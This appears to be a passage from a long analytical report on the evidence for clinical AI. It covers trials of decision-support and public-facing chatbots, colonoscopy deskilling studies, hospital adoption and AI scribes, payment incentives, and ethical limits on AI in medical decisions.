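The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but after adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The direction probably changed because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic saw 1,088 of the patients in the AI group and 401 of the others. The adjusted result could still be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

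As in the earlier study, officers with AI wrote better notes, and expert reviewers were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan recorded in them. But the tool did not significantly change how officers prescribed antibiotics for fever, treated high blood pressure or diagnosed malnutrition. It cost about 4 US cents per patient to run, excluding installation and maintenance, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, so it might pay for itself even if it doesn't improve patients' health.

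The officers seem to have lost more by disregarding good advice than by following bad advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% as safe and appropriate and 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 72% of cases. Better software would not fix this directly, because most of the advice was already sound.

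Penda may also have had less room to improve than other clinics. Korom and colleagues report that an earlier system of fixed reminders, with no AI, helped raise adherence to treatment guidelines from the national level of 40% to over 90% within a year. Other efforts to improve care were under way at the time, but simple rules had apparently dealt with many common mistakes before Penda began using the language model.

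An average can also hide rare but important benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whoosh through a stethoscope while examining an infant. She says she would have missed it "on any other day" and credits the tool with helping her. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. One story cannot show how often this happens. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in deaths or hospital admissions.

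### Chatbots in the hands of the public

Most members of the public, unlike clinical officers, are not trained to know which symptoms matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 people in Britain and asked them to imagine themselves as the patient in written scenarios, such as one about a sudden severe headache at the cinema. Participants named the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

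The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or their own knowledge. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, all from 2024. The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios directly.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right action when working alone |
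|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases. Those who used their normal sources had 1.76 times the odds of naming one, which works out to somewhat under half of cases. The groups were about equally good at choosing what to do. They chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

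Part of the loss happened because participants gave the models incomplete information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and in nine of those the participant never supplied it. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

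Participants also made poor use of the chatbots' replies. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were right, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. In *AI for Healthcare*, Reiter cites the experiment as an example of AI doing badly in messy conditions, because real people get confused, forget and misunderstand things. Reiter argues that a system for patients has to cope with this.

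The usual tests of medical chatbots did not predict any of this. Models sometimes scored over 80% on exam questions about the same conditions while their users scored under 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models, these simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, and their results were unrelated to those of real people on the same scenarios.

The participants were healthy people paid £2.25, and real patients worried about their own symptoms might describe their illness more fully or might panic. Newer models may also do better, since a chatbot could ask good questions to obtain the missing symptoms, or give a single clear instruction so that the user has less to choose from. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether people using them will also do better.

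Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, but only on the quality of their answers. In the study, 149 American physicians compared replies to real questions from doctors. They preferred the replies from OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool, to those from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, although the tool also did best on a set from elsewhere. Nobody in the study had to use the answers to make a decision, so it cannot settle the question Bean and colleagues raise.

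### The Polish colonoscopy study

After working with AI for a period, doctors may also become less able to work without it, which is called deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025).

Four Polish clinics introduced polyp-detecting AI in late 2021 and used it only on some days. Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

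The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age, sex and reason for the examination. But on 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel screening programme, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas because of differences the records did not capture, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

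Chance variation between doctors could also explain some of the drop. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The women therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the missing detections, and they had started with an unusually high rate. Such rates tend to fall back towards the average even when nothing else has changed, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge for the clinics with the highest initial rates.

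In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without AI a few months earlier. The doctors may have become less careful, with the AI only partly making up for it, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. If the doctors had become less careful, randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy may overstate its benefit, because doctors in the comparison group often use AI on other days.

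Experienced doctors are unlikely to forget how to recognise a polyp within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less focused and less motivated when the AI was off, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Harm to patients is also uncertain, because the average number of advanced adenomas barely changed (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after).

### Results from Norway and Japan

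A Norwegian trial is the most direct test of the Polish result so far. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

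| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI. The less experienced doctors appear to have kept part of their improvement, but most of this remaining gain disappears after adjustment. Three of them, who all started with below-average rates, did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, so the final average mainly reflects their better colleagues.

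The Norwegian results are hard to reconcile with an effect as large as the one in Poland, where doctors' adjusted odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the plausible change in the odds of finding a larger polyp ranges from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. But the Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, which may be the ones a less attentive doctor misses. The less experienced doctors also had about a year and a half between the first and last phases, long enough for improvement from ordinary practice to hide a small loss of skill.

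Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*). Over three years, detection in the other rooms did not decline. A letter in reply, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors in the rooms without AI found significantly more large adenomas than those in the rooms with it, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial polyps. That possibility is worth testing properly, but doctors seldom overlook an invasive cancer, so it seems more likely that the two sets of rooms received different patients, despite the researchers' efforts to match them.

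One study therefore suggests deskilling, though it has serious confounders, and two do not. This is too little evidence to dismiss the risk in colonoscopy, and we can learn almost nothing from it about skills such as listening to a heart or working out a diagnosis.

### Skills that trainees may never learn

An experienced doctor who becomes careless may recover with practice, but a trainee who has always worked with AI may never have developed the skill in the first place. Nobody would see a decline in the trainee's performance, because it was never higher.

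There is little evidence on how relying on AI affects novices. The Japanese researchers left out colonoscopies by novices, and the less experienced Norwegian doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 before their trial began. They found more polyps with AI, but only while it was on. The researchers had expected some of the improvement to last, as it would if the AI's markings had taught the doctors where to look. The AI doesn't seem to have taught them much, or to have harmed them.

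Penda's experience is more encouraging. Korom and colleagues report that the share of visits that set off a red warning at some stage fell from 45% to 35% during their study, which suggests that officers learned to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out. They may also have learned what to type to avoid a warning. The researchers did not test these explanations by taking the tool away.

A trial outside medicine, published in 2025, shows how using AI could keep trainees from developing skills. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish school pupils maths exercises with or without GPT-4. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than pupils without AI, but scored 17% lower in an exam where nobody could use it. A version that gave hints instead of answers mostly avoided this harm. To test for the same effect in medicine, researchers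 could randomly assign beginners to train with or without AI and later examine all of them without it.

### Does lost skill matter if the tool is better?

Doctors have given up skills before. Few could now test urine by hand as well as a laboratory does, and patients are better off for the change. If AI is always available and more accurate than any doctor, it might be acceptable for doctors to lose the ability to do the same work unaided.

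Outages alone are a weak answer to this argument, at least for care that can wait. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 30% of patients before AI arrives, 36% with it, and 24% without it once they depend on it. With these invented figures, patients do better on average as long as the AI works more than half the time. At 99% availability, the average detection rate is 35.9%. A clinic can also postpone a colonoscopy until the system is back.

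Emergencies cannot wait for a failed system to be restored, and one failure can affect every patient in a hospital at once. In May 2024, a cyberattack cut staff at Ascension, an American group of about 140 hospitals, off from their electronic records for weeks. Any AI running inside those records would have stopped working too. Smaller failures also happen. Bean and colleagues had to replace 98 participants because the chatbots did not respond to them.

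A better reason to preserve skill is that AI makes mistakes, and doctors need some independent ability to recognise them. In the formula above, deskilling lowers w, the user's accuracy when the tool is wrong. If a tool is right 95% of the time and its users' chance of correcting an error falls from 50% to 10%, their overall accuracy drops by 2 percentage points (5% × 40%). If the tool is right 99% of the time, the drop is 0.4 points, so this objection weakens as models improve. The average may understate the harm, because the remaining errors are likely to involve unusual cases, which doctors also have the least practice with. If thousands of hospitals use the same model, they may also all make the same mistake, whereas doctors who work independently make different ones.

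The Polish clinics already had regular days without AI, and detection fell on those days. If that fall was real, occasional unaided work is not enough to maintain doctors' skills, and clinics might also need to measure each doctor's results on such days.

Some skills remain necessary however good the model becomes, because the model depends on them. In the trial where GPT-4 scored 92%, someone had already questioned and examined the patients. The chatbots in Britain did much worse when people left out symptoms. AI Consult works from what a clinical officer types, so in Nairobi Njeri had to listen to the infant's chest herself and recognise that the heart sounded abnormal.

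## Evidence that clinical AI is adopted faster than its benefit is shown

A hospital overuses clinical AI when it runs a tool that offers no expected gain over a simpler alternative, or whose harms and costs exceed its gain. No study has measured how often this happens. Researchers have counted how many hospitals and doctors use AI, and have found that few AI tools have been tested for their effect on patients' health. The gap between use and testing is large, but it is only indirect evidence of overuse, because an untested tool may still work.

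### How researchers could measure overuse

Researchers measure the overuse of ordinary medical tests by searching insurance records for tests that guidelines advise against, such as scans for simple back pain. They would need to know which tools each hospital runs, which patients staff use them for, and how each tool compares with a simpler one to measure the overuse of AI in the same way. Hospitals rarely publish lists of the AI tools they use, though Deborah Raji, who studies AI auditing at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* that they should. Comparisons with simpler tools exist for only a few products, such as the Epic Deterioration Index, which ranked ward patients less accurately than NEWS in the Yale study.

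The best-documented case of probable overuse is software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, a forerunner of the system in the MASAI trial. The FDA approved it in 1998. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, 2026) recounts that its use spread after Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, began to pay for it in 2001. Large studies found no gain in accuracy. In one, by Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015), radiologists read about 496,000 mammograms with the software and 130,000 without it, and found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 either way.

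That study was not randomised, so it could have missed a small benefit. Current software is also much better, as MASAI showed. But insurers paid for the old version for more than a decade without good evidence that it helped anyone.

### Adoption by hospitals and doctors

In 2024, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI, according to ASTP (2025), the federal office for health information technology. The trade news site Healthcare Dive reports 65% from a survey a year earlier. In 2024, 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI, which includes language models, built into the patient record, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. By 2026, 68% of health systems in a survey covered by Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*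 had adopted AI that writes clinical notes.

Doctors' own use has grown faster. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of physicians use at least one AI tool in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% also counts the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers. These are some of the commonest uses:

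| Use | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Documenting billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summarising patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
| Drafting replies to patients | 9% | 19% |
| Helping with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Most of these uses involve reading and writing rather than diagnosing patients. ASTP likewise found that the fastest-growing uses of predictive AI in hospitals were billing and scheduling. High adoption figures are therefore weak evidence of how often AI influences treatment.

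Healthcare Dive reports that in 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated it for accuracy, 74% had evaluated it for bias, and 79% had done an evaluation after introducing it. But ASTP notes that fewer hospitals did this for all or most of their models, so a hospital that tested one model out of 20 could still be counted. The earlier survey used a stricter criterion, and only 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested the models' accuracy on local data.

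### Tools that staff use without approval

Official figures miss the tools staff find for themselves. In a December 2025 survey of more than 500 American healthcare workers, commissioned by the publisher Wolters Kluwer (2026), 17% admitted using AI that their employer had not authorised. About one in ten had used it for direct patient care, according to the market research firm EMARKETER. Wolters Kluwer sells approved tools, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. But some people who break their employer's rules will not admit it in a survey.

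*Assessment of Non-Institutional AI Tool Usage Among Clinicians* (Pungitore and Mosier, 2026) reports a much higher figure at a medical centre in Arizona, where 43 of the 44 clinicians and medical students who replied had used AI that the institution did not provide. But the survey went to about 2,000 people, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to answer. If none of the people who didn't reply used such tools, the true share would be only about 2%. Also, a tool the institution does not provide is not necessarily one it has forbidden.

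Unapproved use of AI may be sensible. A doctor who asks a chatbot to shorten an email puts no patient at risk if the email contains no patient details. But when doctors use unapproved tools for diagnosis, the hospital cannot check the answers or find out which patients they affected.

### Few authorised tools have trials on patients' health

Two counts of FDA-authorised AI devices looked for evidence of benefit.

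| | Lin and colleagues | Lunde |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 691 | 1,357 |
| Authorised up to | July 2023 | December 2025 |
| Main place searched | FDA decision summaries | Trial registrations linked from FDA summaries |
| Devices with trial evidence | 6 with a randomised trial | 34 with any registered trial |
| Devices tested on patient outcomes | 3 | 3 |

In the smaller count, 323 of the summaries omitted the type of study the maker had done (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*). Of the 34 registered trials in Lunde's count, 28 mainly measured accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health, and companies sponsored 32.

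Both counts miss some evidence. The FDA's summary usually doesn't include trials that began after authorisation, and other researchers have found many more trials by searching journals. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, an October 2026 review, covers 54 randomised trials, and researchers have run at least 44 on colonoscopy software alone.

The totals also include devices that hardly need a trial on survival, such as those that sharpen images. Lin and colleagues' list includes whole scanners with an AI feature, and one recall they record was for grease that showed up on head scans. The share of tools that lack evidence they should have is therefore smaller than the counts suggest, though nobody has worked out how much smaller.

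Trials are scarce because almost 97% of the devices in the smaller count reached the market through a route called 510(k). On this route, a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and that older product may itself have had little clinical testing. Lunde adds that investors in young companies reward FDA clearance more than proof of benefit, so a company gains little by paying for a long trial.

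When researchers do run trials, the results are often favourable. In the October 2026 review, 40 of the 54 trials (74%) favoured AI on the main measure, which was often detection or adherence to treatment rather than health. Some of those results could be due to chance. The review found too little evidence to say whether the tools were worth their cost.

### What recent reviews claim

An April 2026 editorial in *Nature Medicine* says that evidence of clinical AI's value for patients, staff or health systems "remains scarce". Tangermann's *Top Medical Journal Publishes Searing Article Warning Against Medical AI* quotes the editorial as saying that there is often "premature implementation and adoption". The editorial attributes this to the lack of any agreement on how much evidence a claim of clinical benefit needs, and calls for a common framework.

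The same month, the computer scientists Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg argued in the journal that most research measures how models perform on old or carefully controlled data. Their proposals, listed in Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint*, include more randomised trials, outcomes that matter to patients, and monitoring after a tool goes into use. They also suggest that research funding favours novelty over careful testing. According to ICT&Health's *AI in healthcare* (2026), Wiens does not want innovation to stop.

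*AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025), a report from a meeting held by the medical journal *JAMA*, explains why evidence of benefit is hard to get. A tool's effect depends on its screen design, the training staff receive and the hospital where they use it, so a good result in one place may not carry over to another. Most oversight checks whether a tool is safe or whether the hospital followed a procedure, not whether patients do better.

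The 2026 State of Clinical AI report, from the Stanford–Harvard network, is more favourable. As Handler describes it, AI is most consistently useful for making predictions from large amounts of data. In one study, a model using readings from wearable sensors warned of deterioration 8 to 24 hours before the hospital's standard alerts. The report also cites a review of more than 500 studies, of which nearly half tested models on exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data.

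These four findings are not independent. Wiens also co-wrote the *JAMA* report, and Leo Anthony Celi worked on both that report and Lunde's count. They are largely interpretations of the same limited literature. None includes an estimate of how many tools are useless, so it would be wrong to cite them for one.

### AI scribes and clinicians' workload

AI scribes have spread quickly and have some of the better evidence among clinical AI tools. A scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient, transcribes it and drafts a note, which the doctor corrects and signs. *Beyond Time Saved*, an October 2026 paper on evaluating scribes, cites an estimate that physicians spend about two hours on electronic records for every hour with patients.

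*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, an early study of 263 clinicians in six American health systems, reported that the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. But the study had no comparison group, and the tool's novelty may have contributed to the improvement over such a short period.

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, an August 2026 review, identifies two randomised trials as the best evidence. Paul Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. On a workload scale from 0 to 400, scores improved by 39.9 points with DAX Copilot and 31.7 with Nabla. Time spent on notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla compared with usual care. It fell by only 1.7% with DAX Copilot, despite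 the larger improvement in workload, and that drop could be due to chance.

Majid Afshar and colleagues ran the other trial, with 66 clinicians in Wisconsin and Illinois. Exhaustion fell, but professional fulfilment did not rise significantly. In both trials, the clinicians knew whether they had a scribe, which may have influenced how they answered questions about their wellbeing.

Reviews differ on how much work scribes save. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a pooled analysis of 14 studies in which documentation workload fell by 0.71 standard deviations, a moderate effect, although most of the studies were low quality. The August review estimates that documentation time fell by 0.24 standard deviations, with a plausible range from a large saving to a moderate increase. Workload can include how hard the job feels, so both estimates could be right. Scribes probably make paperwork less tiring and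 save a modest amount of time, though the saving varies between clinics.

Nobody has shown that AI scribes make patients healthier. Angus and colleagues note that studies of scribes mostly measure satisfaction and workflow. Doctors who are less exhausted might make fewer mistakes, but Wiens raises the possibility that they might think less carefully about a case if they no longer write it up themselves. Physicians in Lukac's trial said that the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant errors, most often omissions.

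Relief for staff is a good reason to buy a tool, even if patients' health stays the same. But these two trials compared scribes only with ordinary practice. To decide whether scribes are overused, researchers would have to compare them with simpler remedies, such as shorter notes, better templates or fewer documentation rules.

### When better notes lead to higher bills

American doctors usually charge more for a more complex visit, and they have to justify the charge in their notes. For a patient the doctor already knows, Medicare pays roughly $90 for a mid-level visit and $130 for the next level up. An AI scribe that records every problem the patient mentions can move a visit to the higher level.

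If a doctor sees 3,000 patients a year and 5% of visits are billed one level higher, income rises by 3,000 × 0.05 × $40, or $6,000. An AI scribe that costs $3,000 a year would then return twice its price even if it saved the doctor no time. The 5% and the scribe's price are invented, but the example shows why a hospital's return on investment is a poor measure of value. Among the health systems in Fierce Healthcare's survey that could calculate a return, more than half put it at two or more times what they had spent. If that money came from higher charges, insurers and patients paid it.

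Higher charges may be proper if doctors were already doing the extra work without recording it. A fuller note can also help the next doctor. But a scribe can record minor problems that played no part in the visit, and the patient receives the same care in either case.

The evidence on billing is much weaker than the evidence on burnout. In a 2025 policy brief in *npj Digital Medicine*, Tinglong Dai and colleagues cite Riverside Health, a Virginia health system that reported an 11% rise in a standard measure of billable work after it introduced a scribe. It also reported a 14% rise in the number of diagnoses recorded per visit that are of the kind that raise insurance payments. These are the health system's own figures, without a randomised comparison.

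Scribes could also increase spending by freeing time for more appointments. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a multisite study that found modest time savings and a modest rise in weekly visits. Those visits may benefit patients who would otherwise have waited weeks, so higher spending is not always waste. Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024) warn more generally in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* that regulation, payment and companies' business models do not fit together, so AI could raise costs significantly without improving outcomes. This is a prediction, and researchers have not yet measured the effect on total health spending.

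### Running costs that a paper score lacks

A hospital can use NEWS without buying a licence. It has to train nurses and make sure they take the readings, but it would need most of those readings anyway. An AI tool brings additional costs. Angus and colleagues list the licence, training, computing infrastructure, maintenance and monitoring. They add that measuring a tool's effect on health can cost more than developing it.

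Hospitals need to monitor AI models because performance can drift as patients and treatments change, but small hospitals may have too few patients to detect it. If a tool catches 80% of deteriorating patients and a hospital has 50 such patients a year, chance alone could make the annual figure anything from about 69% to 91%, so a real fall to 70% could easily go unnoticed. With 500 such patients, the range narrows to about 76% to 84%. Half of America's critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, already used predictive AI in 2024, according to Healthcare Dive.

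Even large hospitals struggle to validate AI. Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, said he did not believe that a single American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. This opinion is sweeping, given how many hospitals report doing some evaluation. A clinical score can also become less accurate over time, but its rules change only when someone publishes a new version, whereas a supplier may update an AI model several times a year.

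Staff also have to review what the tool produces. If a doctor spends two minutes correcting each of 20 notes a day, an AI scribe must save 40 minutes before the doctor gains any time. Better models should reduce the time spent on corrections.

Electricity is a minor expense by comparison. Google estimated in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, 10,000 requests would use 2.4 kilowatt-hours, about what an electric oven uses in an hour. Long conversations use more, and the estimate excludes training the model, but the cost of electricity is unlikely to determine whether a hospital should buy a tool.

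### Payment and contracts

Payment rules can encourage hospitals to adopt one kind of AI and avoid another. Fooken and colleagues model a doctor's financial gain from AI as B − θx, where B is the money saved by having the tool's help, x is the number of paid readings the tool replaces, and θ is the profit on each reading. In their example, B is 0.25 and θ is 0.5. A tool that helps a radiologist read a scan replaces no paid readings, so the doctor gains 0.25. A tool that reads the scan alone replaces one, so the gain is 0.25 − 0.5, a loss of 0.25.

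The model predicts that if doctors influence the rules, AI that assists them will be used too much and AI that replaces them too little. This prediction is theoretical. American radiology organisations did support assistive AI and oppose fully autonomous reading in 2020, but partly because they doubted its performance, and those doubts may have been justified at the time. Danish hospital doctors are salaried, so they would not lose a fee if AI read a scan.

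Sources differ on how much insurers directly encourage adoption. Lunde argues that paying for FDA-cleared devices rewards clearance regardless of benefit. Angus and colleagues say that insurers pay nothing for most uses of AI and less than the full cost of the rest. Direct fees probably explain adoption in a few cases, such as the old mammogram software. AI scribes and billing tools can spread without a separate fee because they increase a hospital's other income.

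Tools inside the patient record have another advantage, which is that switching one on can seem almost free. There is also less reason to switch it off, because if the price of the record system includes the tool, removing it saves no licence fee and means redesigning the work staff had built around it. A multi-year contract has a similar effect. Such contracts are mostly confidential, so there is little evidence on how often their terms keep a poor tool in use.

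Hospitals also need evidence to justify removing a tool. Angus and colleagues warn that a health system without enough patients, expertise and money cannot tell whether a tool is helping, or when to drop it. A hospital that did not measure its results before adopting a tool has no baseline for judging later results.

### Should hospitals wait for trials?

Waiting for trial results also has drawbacks. The MASAI trial began enrolling women in 2021 and published its main result in 2026, by which time newer software was available. Angus and colleagues consider it impractical to rely on conventional randomised trials for every tool, because each tool might need several trials to cover all its uses. Researchers had to enrol more than 400,000 people to test whether a smartwatch could detect an irregular heartbeat.

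A hospital can compare the harm of waiting for a trial with the harm of adopting a bad tool. Suppose a tool has a 30% chance of preventing 20 deaths a year, a 10% chance of causing 10, and a 60% chance of making no difference. Adopting it immediately would save an average of 5 lives a year (0.3 × 20 − 0.1 × 10), so waiting two years for a trial would forgo an average of 10 lives saved. After the trial, the hospital would use the tool only if it worked, which would save an average of 6 lives a year. At one extra life a year, it would take ten years after the trial to make up the loss.

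Waiting looks poor on those figures, and the hospital would do better to switch the tool on for a randomly chosen half of its wards. It would then give up only 5 lives during the trial and make up the loss in five years. It would also learn whether the tool works, and could stop paying for it if it doesn't. Angus and colleagues point out that other industries routinely run quick randomised comparisons of their software, while health systems rarely do so for their business operations. Scribes suit this approach because a hospital can measure time and exhaustion within a few months.

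Some useful AI also spreads too slowly. In *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation*, the cardiologist Topol contrasts well-tested imaging tools that hospitals neglect with language models they adopt on little evidence. In *Have LLMs improved patient outcomes?*, Marcus quotes Topol's conclusion that there is "very little evidence" that language models improve health outcomes. But Topol's examples of neglected tools need the same scrutiny. One estimates the health of the thymus, an immune organ, from a chest scan, and a doctor may have no treatment to offer a patient with a poor score.

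Defenders of AI can fairly point out that much ordinary medicine lacks strong evidence too. Jeremy Howick and colleagues examined 1,567 treatments covered by Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of trials, and reported in 2022 that only 5.6% had high-quality evidence of benefit. Angus and colleagues say that hospitals also seldom test how they organise care, whether or not AI is involved. There is only weak evidence that warning scores such as NEWS prevent deaths, so a hospital that requires a mortality trial for an AI tool but not for NEWS is applying a double standard.

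A hospital that replaces NEWS with a model takes on new expenses and a system that is harder to check. It is therefore reasonable to ask for more evidence before switching than before keeping a cheap tool, and the same standard would apply to an expensive new product without AI.

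## Medical decisions that law or ethics reserves for people

Some people object to AI making certain medical decisions, even if trials show that it helps patients. One way to test their objections is to ask whether they would still hold if the AI made better decisions than the clinician.

### Someone must answer for a mistake

When a doctor makes a serious mistake, the patient can demand an explanation, sue, or complain to a board that can take away the doctor's licence. A program has no licence that a board could take away. Li (2026) argues in *Metis AI* that bearing personal responsibility is part of what makes something a judgement. On this view, an algorithm that produces the same words as a doctor's signed diagnosis has not made a judgement, because it bears no responsibility for them.

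The argument would hold even if AI became more accurate. But it shows only that someone must be accountable for the decision, and that could be a company. In 2018 the FDA authorised a system, now called LumineticsCore, that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes without a clinician reading them. Its maker accepts liability for its errors. A patient can get compensation this way, but not an explanation from a person who considered the case.

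Requiring a doctor's signature can make accountability worse. If the machine is right far more often than the doctor, the doctor has little basis for overruling it but still takes the blame when the machine is wrong. Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *It's still 100% on me*, interviewed 19 American physicians about a mock-up of a tool that recommends drugs and doses. The physicians would avoid using its recommendations because they were uncertain about their legal liability, which would leave their patients worse off if the recommendations were good.

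A focus on doctors may also miss where much of the harm occurs. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools*, examined 31 American lawsuits and reported harms. None involved a claim against a physician for a decision made with AI. Most of the cases about clinical decisions concerned insurers and state agencies that had overruled the patient's doctor. When tools for doctors performed badly, complaints usually led to their withdrawal, but patients had to go to court to stop the tools that insurers and agencies used. Malpractice claims often settle privately, so the absence of such cases doesn't prove that doctors' use of AI is harmless.

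### What the patient wants

The right treatment depends partly on what matters to the patient. In 1981 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked 37 healthy volunteers to imagine that they had cancer of the larynx. Surgery offered the better chance of survival but would take away their natural voice, which radiotherapy would preserve. About one in five would have chosen radiotherapy. A model that ranked treatments by survival would recommend the wrong one to those people, even if it predicted survival perfectly.

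Li gives the example of a 72-year-old with advanced lung cancer whose family disagrees about how aggressively to treat it. The oncologist has the same scans as an AI system, but also has to judge whether a daughter who insists on treatment is expressing the patient's wishes or her own grief. Li argues that this kind of knowledge forms during conversation and that turning it into data destroys it, so larger models will not solve the problem.

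That prediction may be wrong. Language models can hold conversations too, and a patient might reveal more in an hour with a chatbot than in ten minutes with a busy doctor. Nobody has shown that a chatbot can handle a divided family well, but researchers could test it. The argument from the patient's authority would hold even if the machines improved, because no amount of knowledge about cancer lets a doctor or a machine decide for someone else how much keeping their voice matters.

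### Human presence

Balsano, Cabitza and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, set out the position of the Italian Society of Internal Medicine. They welcome AI that helps with diagnosis or paperwork, but say that the physician must always make the final judgement and that contact with AI should never replace the clinician. One reason they give is that studies had not yet shown language models to be better than clinical judgement, though better models could change that. Another is that good care includes empathy and attention to the whole person.

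Machines can already write replies that people find kind. In experiments with more than 6,000 people, published in 2025, Matan Rubin and colleagues showed participants replies written by a language model. Participants rated a reply as more empathic when they believed it came from a human, so for these readers, better wording could not fully replace the belief that another person cared.

Other people are more comfortable with a machine. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, participants disclosed more to an on-screen interviewer when they thought a computer was running it than when they thought a person was. The value of human presence is therefore a good reason to offer patients a person, even when a machine is more accurate, but a weaker reason to stop them from choosing the machine.

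### Consent and the right to refuse AI

The bioethicist Holm (2024) proposes that patients should at least have a right to know that AI played a part in their care, how it did so and what data it used. Holm would add rights to contest a decision, get a second opinion and receive "human only" care.

Patients have a right to know when AI is used in their care, even if it performs better than a person, but that right needs limits. Hospitals do not ask for consent to each machine in the laboratory, and most patients would learn very little from a form listing every algorithm. Disclosure is most useful when patients might choose differently if they knew, such as when a chatbot rather than a nurse is answering their messages.

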